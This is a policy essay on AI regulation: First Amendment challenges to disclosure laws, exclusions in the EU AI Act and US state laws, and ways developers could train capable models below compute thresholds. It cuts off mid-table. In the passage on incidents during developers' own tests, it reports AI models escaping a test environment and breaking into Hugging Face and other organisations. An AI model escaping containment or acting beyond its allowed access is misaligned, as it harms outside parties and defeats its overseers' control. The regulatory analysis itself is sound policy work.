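None of the AI testing and transparency laws enacted by late 2026 appears to let a developer refuse to comply on grounds of conscience. No developer is known to have asked for a religious exemption either. The nearest equivalent is the claim that a disclosure law forces a company to speak. The First Amendment restricts compelled speech of this kind.

The leading case concerns California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics such as its sources, its size and whether it includes personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow.

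Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his order. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. He also found nothing in the statute to suggest that California wanted to influence what the models say. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers.

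The outcome depends largely on how strictly judges review the law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes the dispute over the standard of review.

| Standard | What the state must show | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary | Judge Bernal |
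| Rational basis | A reasonable ground for requiring the disclosure | California and its supporters |

Transformer warns that a broad victory for xAI could endanger California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Such a victory looked unlikely after the appeal hearing on November 18, 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they had published no decision by November 28.

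Companies sometimes win such cases in the same court, the Ninth Circuit. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Judge Smith, 2024), it ruled for Musk's social media company against a California law that required platforms to report on how they moderate content such as hate speech. In November 2026 it struck down California's ban on compulsory workplace meetings about politics or unions, according to Legal 500's *Ninth Circuit Holds That California's Captive-Audience Ban Violates The First Amendment* (2026). xAI's claim is weaker because a list of datasets is closer to plain fact than the contested opinions those two laws dealt with.

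Exceptions can weaken a law in speech cases too, because they may suggest that the state does not take the law's purpose seriously. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* lists three in California's AB 2013, for models used only for cybersecurity, only for operating aircraft, or only for national defence. These are easy to defend, since ordinary consumers do not choose between such models. New York's medical exemption similarly survived because it fitted the law's purpose.

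### Code and model weights as speech

Developers who want to publish a model can make a different argument, based on free speech. In the 1990s the US government required licences to export encryption software, and programmers who wanted to post their code online sued. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts have also accepted that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, and that the government has more room to regulate those functions.

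Courts have not settled whether this protection extends to model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. People can read source code but learn little from reading weights, so the function of weights seems to matter far more than their expression. The argument for protection is that researchers share their work by publishing weights, which others study and build on. A free speech claim would be strongest against a law that required official permission before release, because courts are especially suspicious of licences to publish. A duty to test a model and report the result, with no official power to block publication, would be easier to defend.

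### How far the comparison with conscience goes

It is hard to tell whether a company objects on principle or out of commercial interest. According to National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026), xAI calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint and says the law would help competitors. xAI also makes its free-speech argument in that complaint. A substitute duty could help to distinguish the motives. If California offered to receive the summaries in confidence, a company worried only about competitors should accept, while one that objected to compelled speech might still refuse.

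Free-speech law does not require such a test. Judges consider what kind of speech the state compels and how good its reasons are, so a company with purely commercial motives has as good a claim as one acting on principle. The consequences can also be wider, since a ruling that AB 2013 violates free speech would set a precedent for every developer, while an exemption for the Amish would free a small religious community. Although xAI has challenged the law only as it applies to xAI, its competitors could use the same reasoning.

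A duty to be tested is less open to a compelled-speech objection than a duty to publish. Testing a model with questions about nerve agents is conduct, and a company that lets inspectors do it has not said anything. The company could still object to a warrantless search or the loss of trade secrets, but those are different claims. Requiring it to report the score does compel speech, though only about a measured fact.

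Published safety frameworks are more exposed to legal challenge, because a company has to explain how it judges catastrophic risk. In a November 2026 ruling on California's climate laws, the Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked compulsory reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If judges treated AI similarly, requirements to publish test scores would be easier to defend than requirements to publish risk forecasts. California and New York chose disclosure over outside testing because it demanded less of companies, but it may prove harder to defend in court. If courts blocked the published frameworks, Illinois's audits would suffer too, since they check whether a company follows its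 framework.

Supporters of AB 2013 consider the objection a familiar industry tactic. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summaries to an ingredient label and recall that food manufacturers resisted nutrition labels for decades. The comparison works well for dataset sizes and sources, but less well when a state asks how a company removes political bias from its data, because officials could use the answer to pressure a company whose politics they dislike. That danger is the best reason to take speech claims seriously even when a wealthy company makes them, and it grows as more people get their information from AI.

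There is also a case for excusing a few sincere objectors from a useful law, since the state avoids forcing them to choose between the law and their faith, and may lose little protection if they live far apart. In a brief supporting the Amish, Alabama and 20 other states (2025) pointed out that 46 states grant religious exemptions from school vaccination, although their count includes West Virginia, where the exemption is in dispute. They feared that repeals of these exemptions reflect growing hostility to religion.

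There are so few frontier developers, xAI among them, that excusing even one from testing could significantly weaken a state's safety regime. A conscience exemption suits individual employees better. If an engineer refused on moral grounds to coax a model into designing a weapon, even for a safety test, the company could give the work to a colleague and the model would still be tested.

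## Exclusions for research, internal use, defence and open release

If a developer's work fits the law's definition of research, defence or open release, the law does not apply to it, or applies only in part. The developer does not have to apply for this scope exclusion or prove a sincere belief. Developers therefore have a reason to make their work fit these definitions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how companies could do this under the EU AI Act.

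They looked for letter-of-the-law avoidance, which they call "avoision", and counted only tactics that would also save the company money. They sorted the tactics into three tiers by the part of the Act that a company targets.

| Target | Effect if it works | Possible tactic in AI | Earlier case in another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act's scope | The Act does not apply | Have a person outside the EU pass on the AI's conclusions, so that its output is arguably not used in the EU | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which EU rules on genetic modification did not cover |
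| An exemption | Some or all duties disappear | Describe commercial development as scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
| A category | Lighter duties apply | Market a tool for schools as a general-purpose model, not as a high-risk education system | Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck, which faced looser environmental rules than a car |

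Companies have a financial reason to seek an exclusion. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, so companies also have a strong reason to stay within the exclusion's wording.

Most of the AI tactics are hypothetical. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the Act, which was new when they wrote, and courts had not yet interpreted it. Some tactics would probably fail, such as adding a human decision-maker and claiming that the software only gives advice and has no autonomy. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes software that sorts job applications, which normally advises a recruiter, so a human decision at the end is unlikely to take a tool outside the law.

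### Research

The AI Act excludes research in two provisions. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, and this exclusion can be permanent. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model, but only until it is placed on the market or put into service.

According to the Act's preamble, these exclusions are meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, but they do not cover real-world trials of high-risk systems. A company that tests such a system outside a laboratory or simulation must follow the Act's rules for these trials, even if it has not released the product.

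The main loophole in Article 2(6) is that its research exemption does not clearly leave out commercial research. A company could label a project as science, build a dataset or model without following the Act, and later let its product team reuse the results. Yew and colleagues call this "willful blindness", because the company knows that research tends to end up in products but does not track it. The final product would still have to comply when it went on sale, so the loophole matters most if regulators need to know how the company built the earlier parts. It also matters more if the company keeps using the product without ever selling it.

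Yew and colleagues also object that a company can claim the exclusion without publishing its findings, or use the appeal of creative, open-ended research to keep talented people from joining competitors. These practices may conflict with the Act's aim of fair competition, but a safety test would not prevent them.

Academics have the opposite complaint. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that the exclusion is too narrow for researchers who publish their models. Article 2(6) protects someone who puts a system into service for research, but it does not mention placing one on the market, and under the Act even a free release can count as placing a system on the market. A university group that uploads an exam-scoring model to a public site such as GitHub may therefore lose the exclusion, although major machine-learning conferences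 encourage authors to share their code and models.

The group would then have the same duties as a company selling a high-risk system. It would have to manage risks throughout the system's life, document its data and design choices, and protect the system against attack. Few research groups have the money or staff for this. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million.

This reading of the Act is open to dispute. The Act counts a free download as placing on the market only "in the course of a commercial activity", and under an EU guide to product law, occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not normally count as commercial. Wernick and Meding prefer a broad reading, partly because public bodies use many high-risk systems and a narrow reading would let too many providers escape the Act. They concede that regulators are unlikely to pursue universities first. They estimate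 a more than 50% chance that the Act will influence research, but they base this on a comparison with the EU's data protection law, which caused difficulties for medical research. A cautious university lawyer might advise against publishing even without a prosecution.

Both complaints can be right, because the boundary depends heavily on whether a model is released. A company can say it is still doing research if it keeps a powerful model to itself, while an academic may become a provider by sharing a modest one. The European Commission has recognised that researchers need guidance on both articles. According to Wernick and Meding, the Commission justified the urgency of its amending proposal of late 2025 mainly by the needs of medical AI.

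### Internal use

A company deploys a model internally when its own staff use it for real work and nobody outside has access. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain why this can be riskier than a public release. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse dangerous requests. An internal model may also have permission to read private code, change it or start training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do. Customers and outside researchers, who might notice a problem in a released product, never see the internal model.

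Kwon and Casper compared how the EU's rules, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act treat internal use. The last is a federal bill from September 2025 that would require developers to take part in government evaluations.

| Rules | How they cover internal use | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use" | The Code requires a detailed report on a model only when the company places it on the market |
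| California SB 53 | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries | Developers do not have to register, and nobody checks the summaries independently |
| New York RAISE Act | Almost the same duties as California's, plus registration every two years | It covers only models developed, deployed or operating in New York, and registration does not reveal which models a company uses internally |
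| Federal bill | Developers would have to hand over code, data and model weights on request | The ban on deployment without compliance would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody |

California and New York require a large developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to how long staff use the model, how many of them use it, or how much the company relies on the results. Suppose a thousand employees use one model to draft emails, while three engineers let another run experiments and start training new models. If the word means the number of users, only the email model would require a review, although the other is probably more dangerous.

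The missing definition is a limited gap. It affects when a company must review its assessments before expanding internal use, but not the quarterly summaries or the duty to describe risks from internal use. The summaries have a separate weakness, because they give the state the company's conclusions without the test data behind them.

In Europe, the Act probably covers AI systems used internally, but it is less clear whether it covers general-purpose models used that way. The Act's rule on scope refers only to placing such models on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, part of the preamble, which treats a model as if it were on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Recitals are not binding, as Wernick and Meding point out about another passage. A company could also argue that it has put nothing into service in the EU because it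 uses the model only in its American offices.

Even rules with clear coverage may not keep up with a model that changes every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further, connects to new tools and adapts to its work throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but each change was small enough for the company to call immaterial. California and New York let the company write the criteria for when a modified model requires a new disclosure. The EU's Code requires an update when capabilities change materially. This is better than a fixed date, but it also depends on the developer's judgement.

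Regulators also have to find out whom to ask. Under the federal bill, they could demand a model's weights only if they already knew which company had built it. A whistleblower might tell them. California protects employees who work on the relevant risks and report concerns, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

### Incidents during developers' own tests

In 2026, several AI systems caused harm outside the companies that built them while still being tested before release. In one case, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Anthropic also disclosed that its systems had breached other organisations.

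California's SB 53, in force at the time, requires developers to report critical safety incidents even if the model is unreleased. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must note any connection with internal use. But an escape from a test does not automatically count as a critical safety incident, and a company might dispute that a safety test counts as "use".

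The EU's Code of Practice nominally goes further, because its signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life. But the European Commission could not enforce the rules for these models until August 2026, after the July break-in. Another difficulty is that Article 2(8) excludes "testing" before release from the Act. The exclusion does not cover real-world trials, but that limit might not help, because it was meant for planned trials of high-risk systems, not a laboratory test that escapes by accident.

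New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect. The federal government later issued ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, including confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. The practices are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

General laws without a research exclusion may apply more widely. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks. In a lawsuit over deceptive and unfair practices, Florida's attorney general cited the Hugging Face incident and asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT. These proceedings can punish a company or stop its work,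 but they do not require anyone to test a model beforehand. Australia plans a more specific duty requiring companies to report rogue AI agents to both the affected organisation and a national security agency.

### Defence

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble describes international law as the more suitable framework for military AI. A practical reason for the exclusion is that a public account of how a targeting system fails would help an enemy.

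The article excludes only systems that are "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act applies to a system that a company sells to both an army and a hospital. The Act also applies if a police force later borrows a military system, and the preamble makes the police force responsible for compliance. Ordinary law enforcement does not count as national security, although the two can be hard to separate in counter-terrorism work.

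Suppose a contractor builds software for an army that finds people in drone footage, and a rescue service wants to use it after an earthquake. If the civilian version counted as high-risk, the Act would require records of its training data and tests. But the contractor had no duty to keep those records when it built the software, and some of them may be secret. The rescue service would struggle to reconstruct them. It would have to do without the tool, pay for new tests or use it without proper evidence.

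A developer could exploit the same gap by doing the riskiest development under a defence contract and selling a civilian version later. The Act would apply to the civilian version but not to its earlier development. Secrecy makes this harder to detect, because an outside regulator may be unable to check whether every earlier use was military.

The problem is smaller for the largest general-purpose models, because Article 2(3) refers to AI systems and not to models. If a company sells a chatbot to the public and supplies the same model to a defence ministry, it presumably keeps its duties for the public model. But a separate version built only for the military could have different capabilities and fewer safeguards, and tests of the public version would not reveal these differences.

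### Open release in the EU

According to the AI Act's preamble, free and open-source software supports research, innovation and economic growth. Article 2(12) therefore excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act. The exclusion does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices or systems with special transparency duties, such as chatbots.

Article 53(2) gives developers of open general-purpose models narrower relief. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, a developer must let others use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use.

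A model loses this relief if it poses systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models. The EU therefore spares small open projects some paperwork without excusing the largest open models from safety evaluation. However, regulators might decide that a model poses systemic risk only after its developer has published the weights. They could then demand an evaluation, but nobody could recall the copies already made.

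Some companies may claim the benefits of openness without offering much of it, which Yew and colleagues call "open-washing". A developer might withhold documentation, require users to sign up or attach a restrictive licence. It could also publish a model that only a very large company can afford to run, or leave out the safety filters that others would need to use it legally. Leaving out the filters matters most for safety, because it leaves dangerous work to people who may lack the skill to do it.

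The Act does not define a free and open-source licence, which gives companies some room for these tactics, though Commission guidelines have narrowed that room. Wernick and Meding explain that a general-purpose model can still qualify if its licence restricts uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, but not if the licence allows only research. This rule prevents companies from calling a restricted model open, but a cautious academic who permits only scientific use also loses the relief for open models.

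### The US exclusion of open-weight models

In the United States, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order dated June 2, 2026, told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified benchmark. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Under Section 3, the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

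The order does not mention open-weight models. Their exclusion comes from the framework, which the government has refused to publish. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text in August and then sued. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), they include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.

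Accounts of the framework's contents therefore rely on people who attended government briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests* reports that, at a meeting on August 4, officials told developers including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI that open-weight models would not be put through the tests. People familiar with the meeting told Mitchell that officials were considering adding open models later.

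The exclusion affects whom the government invites and whose models it can examine in advance, although it releases nobody from a duty because the scheme is voluntary. It could also become the starting point for a compulsory law, and companies could then easily exploit the definition. Every model is closed until its developer publishes the weights, so a company could announce an open release, skip the tests and then postpone publication or attach a restrictive licence.

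The independent researcher Burak Oktenli makes a serious case for the exclusion in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He points out that a closed developer controls the model it submits, along with the safeguards and the servers, but once a developer publishes weights, anyone can retrain the model or connect it to other tools. A federal test of an open model could be out of date within days and still give users a misleading impression of official approval. Oktenli would concentrate testing on systems that can act, such as an agent with passwords and network access, and encourage open developers to publish evaluations that others can reproduce.

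He also argues that compulsory tests would favour large companies, which can afford months of legal work. He says open models improve security because outside researchers can inspect them, and because a power station can run one on its own computers without sending sensitive data to a supplier. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued more broadly against regulation, warning that any rules would be "obsolete 48 hours" after the government adopted them. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Cairncross also wants the administration to support American open-source AI.

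These arguments are stronger against relying on a single test than against testing at all. If a model can plan a serious cyberattack before release, its modified copies probably can too. A pre-release test therefore gives a minimum estimate of the danger, though someone could make the model more dangerous later. It is also the last chance to withhold the model. The concern about months of legal costs applies less to a voluntary review that lasts up to 30 days.

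Critics fear that the exclusion will help Chinese developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who sees "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser and one of the researchers behind the avoidance taxonomy, said the treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost". But Chinese companies could have declined a voluntary test, and the US government can download and examine their open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, an AI policy lobbyist, told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models, and that limits on access and government purchasing would deal with them separately.

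Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, which would remove the difference in treatment. Anthropic would benefit commercially if open competitors faced the same delays. Jay Clayton, who chairs the federal task force on advanced AI, has warned that people can misuse open models once they are public, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He did not call for including them in the tests.

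Others would reward developers for testing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting large laboratories from antitrust law so that they could cooperate against security threats. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed independent risk evaluations. Testing would be required only in exchange for this protection, so a developer that did not need it could still publish an untested model.

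People who disagree about regulation have criticised the secrecy, which makes the exclusion harder to judge. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, accepted that the government might need to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the large companies that have seen the rules gain an advantage over open-source developers, most of whom the government left out of the preview. If the definition of a covered model stays secret, a smaller developer cannot tell whether its model is exempt or the government has overlooked it.

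### Machinery and other regulated products

Legislators can also exclude a whole industry because other safety laws already apply to it. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in certain regulated products, including machinery, toys, connected devices and medical devices. During negotiations over the AI Omnibus, the law that postponed the high-risk rules, the European Parliament tried to remove all these products from the Act. Caroli (2026) reports in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the dispute nearly prevented an agreement.

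Parliament argued that manufacturers already had to follow detailed safety rules, and that further rules would duplicate work and raise costs. It wanted the Commission to add AI requirements to each industry's own law later. A maker of industrial robots, for example, would deal with one set of rules and one familiar regulator.

Most member states initially resisted Parliament's plan to move products out of the AI Act and under separate rules for each industry. Those rules could contradict one another, and the bodies writing technical standards for the Act would have had to redo parts of their work. The plan also set no date for the new rules, so a product could have left the Act years before its industry's law covered a faulty vision system or an unpredictable controller.

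German Chancellor Friedrich Merz supported the exemption and lobbied other governments and the Commission for it. Talks broke down about a week before the final deal, and France and Italy then moved towards Germany's position. On May 7, 2026, the negotiators agreed on a much smaller change, which removed machinery from the Act's framework but kept the other eleven product sectors in it.

The deal also limits the gap for machinery by requiring the Commission to add suitable AI requirements to the machinery rules before August 2, 2028, when the high-risk duties begin for the other product sectors. Technical standards will link the two sets of rules in the meantime. If the Commission meets the deadline with requirements of similar strength, manufacturers will still be regulated, but by a different regulator. If it is late, a robot with AI safety controls could face fewer AI-specific duties than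 a connected toy.

The compromise may also give manufacturers a new boundary to exploit, because some products could plausibly belong to more than one sector. A robot that lifts hospital patients, for example, might count as machinery or as a medical device. If the machinery rules turned out to be weaker, its manufacturer would have a reason to emphasise the lifting and play down the medical purpose.

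## Exemption by size: compute and revenue thresholds

A threshold exemption depends on a number, which leaves less room for dispute than the question of whether a robot is a machine or a medical device. California's SB 53, for example, uses 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators use these numbers as stand-ins for danger, which is harder for companies and officials to measure.

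### Why laws count compute and revenue

The argument for compute thresholds relies on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably as its developer uses more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). If more compute usually makes a model more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, a compute threshold picks out the models that most need testing. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) accepts such thresholds as an imprecise but easy way to select those models.

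Developers also know their compute in advance, because a large training run takes planning and a reserved supply of chips. They can't test a model's capabilities until it exists. The EU AI Act relies on this advance knowledge of compute when it requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

Revenue indicates whether a company can pay for lawyers and auditors, and roughly how widely people use its products, but it is a poor measure of what a particular model can do. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they conceded in the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that those companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

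### Thresholds in force and proposed

California, New York and Illinois now use definitions that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls materially identical. New York adopted them by amendment. The first version of its law, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to models that had cost more than $100 million in compute, and it measured a developer's size by its total spending on training. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the switch from compute spending to revenue. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the governor has since signed the amended text.

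Anthropic has proposed different company thresholds for federal law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) takes the figures from Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, the basis for the company's draft bill.

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Company threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | More than 10²⁵ operations | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
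| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | More than 10²⁶, at a cost above $100 million | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Anthropic's framework | "Very large models" | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research |

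In the three states, a developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it does not have to publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments or report on internal use, and in Illinois it does not have to undergo an audit. The revenue threshold therefore exempts these developers from nearly all the duties that concern testing.

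A start-up that raised $3 billion from investors and trained one of the world's most capable models, but had no sales, would be exempt from the stricter duties under the state laws. Anthropic's research-spending test would cover it if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and New York's 2025 version would have covered it once its spending on frontier training passed $100 million. The state tests are broader for conglomerates because they count revenue from every line of business. A retailer with $50 billion in sales and a modest AI division would qualify as large if it trained a frontier model, but Anthropic's tests might exempt it.

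The state laws combine a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls or that share its owner. A large company therefore cannot avoid the stricter duties by moving its models into a subsidiary with no sales. The laws do not count the revenue of an investor or business partner that has no control over the developer. They also use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose sales rose from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not face the stricter duties until 2028.

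### Relief for mid-sized companies in Europe

The EU reduces paperwork for high-risk systems based on company size. The AI Omnibus extended concessions for small and medium-sized enterprises to "small mid-caps". Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* defines these as companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

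These companies can submit simpler technical documentation and run a quality management system suited to their size. Penalties must also be proportionate, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing on the final negotiations. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* also lists lighter registration duties and better access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI under supervision. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from ACT, a trade association that lobbied for the changes, says that the bodies that certify products must now accept the simplified documents.

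Under the concession, a mid-sized company must still meet the safety requirements. That makes it easier to defend than a full exemption, since a faulty medical system can injure a patient whatever the size of its maker. But it weakens the deterrent, because the AI Act caps fines for smaller firms at the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover, rather than the higher. A company with a turnover of €150 million that broke the high-risk rules would face a fine of at most €4.5 million (3% of turnover) instead of €15 million.

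### Four ways to gain capability below a compute threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos describe techniques that developers could use to make a model more capable without crossing a compute threshold. When they wrote, a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They do not claim that any developer had used these techniques to avoid the law.

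Developers usually train a model on a broad dataset, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, specialised one. If a law counts only the compute used in the first stage, a developer can end that stage below the threshold and call the rest of the training fine-tuning. The executive order did not make clear whether compute used in fine-tuning counted.

Fine-tuning normally takes less than 1% of the cost of the first stage, so Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a rule that would separate routine adjustments from disguised retraining. They used a scaling law in which a model's error rate on test data, its loss, falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. They treated a 2% fall in loss as the smallest reliable improvement, since results vary by about 1% by chance. The required increase in compute is then

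0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or about 14.4%. They rounded this to 15% and proposed counting fine-tuning only above that level. The rule could miss some important changes, because they also cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

The state laws have no such allowance. They count the computing operations used in the original training run plus those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. If a developer uses 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and 1 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning, the total of 1.05 × 10²⁶ puts the model over the threshold. Under the 15% rule, the fine-tuning would not count, because it adds only 10.5%.

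A gap may remain if two unrelated companies split the training of a model. California defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. This sensibly exempts a hobbyist who makes a small change to someone else's huge model. But if one company trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another added 5 × 10²⁵, each could argue that it had not met the threshold itself. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a person to include a group "acting in concert", which would make a deliberate split harder to defend.

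A developer can also reuse an old model to train a new one. In knowledge distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Two related techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation, use trained agents to speed up the training of new ones. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the necessary compute by up to about a factor of ten.

A tenfold saving is probably too high an estimate for a student model that has to match its teacher. Some of their examples show only that the student is smaller, not that it is equally capable. In a comparison at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than models trained without a teacher, a 2.5-fold saving. Reincarnation cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new agent only had to match the old one, but by a factor of 2 to 5 when it had to do better.

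New York's 2025 version covered a model distilled from a frontier model (a "student" of that "teacher") if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. The amendment removed this clause. California's law and the definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315 before final passage, contain no equivalent. A student is normally a new model, not a modified version of its teacher, so the teacher's compute probably does not count towards the student's total in any of the three states.

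A company could therefore train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private and sell a student below it. The state laws would still cover the teacher, including a large developer's internal use of it. But the student, which the public would use, would need no transparency report.

In **model expansion**, a developer trains a small model, adds untrained parts and continues training, instead of training a large model from scratch. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report compute savings of 20% to 76%, depending on the method. Many of the experiments used small models such as BERT and GPT-2, so the savings could differ for frontier models.

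**Compute at the time of use.** Inference is the computation a finished model performs to answer a request. A developer can run a model longer on each answer, or have it produce many answers and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute lets a developer cut training compute about a hundredfold with no loss of performance. Gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training.

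If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, one that uses a thousand times the compute costs a dollar, which is too expensive for most chatbots. The expense is less likely to deter rare but serious misuse, because someone looking for a flaw in a bank's software might pay a dollar, or even ten thousand dollars, for the right answer. When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason at length, the states count the compute used in that training, but not the compute the model then uses for each answer.

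### An example against the 10²⁶ threshold

Suppose a developer wants a model as capable as one that would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train from scratch. The table applies each estimate to that target, assuming the law counts only the operations used to build the new model.

| Route | Operations counted | Above 10²⁶ (three states)? | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with 9 × 10²⁵, then fine-tune with 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
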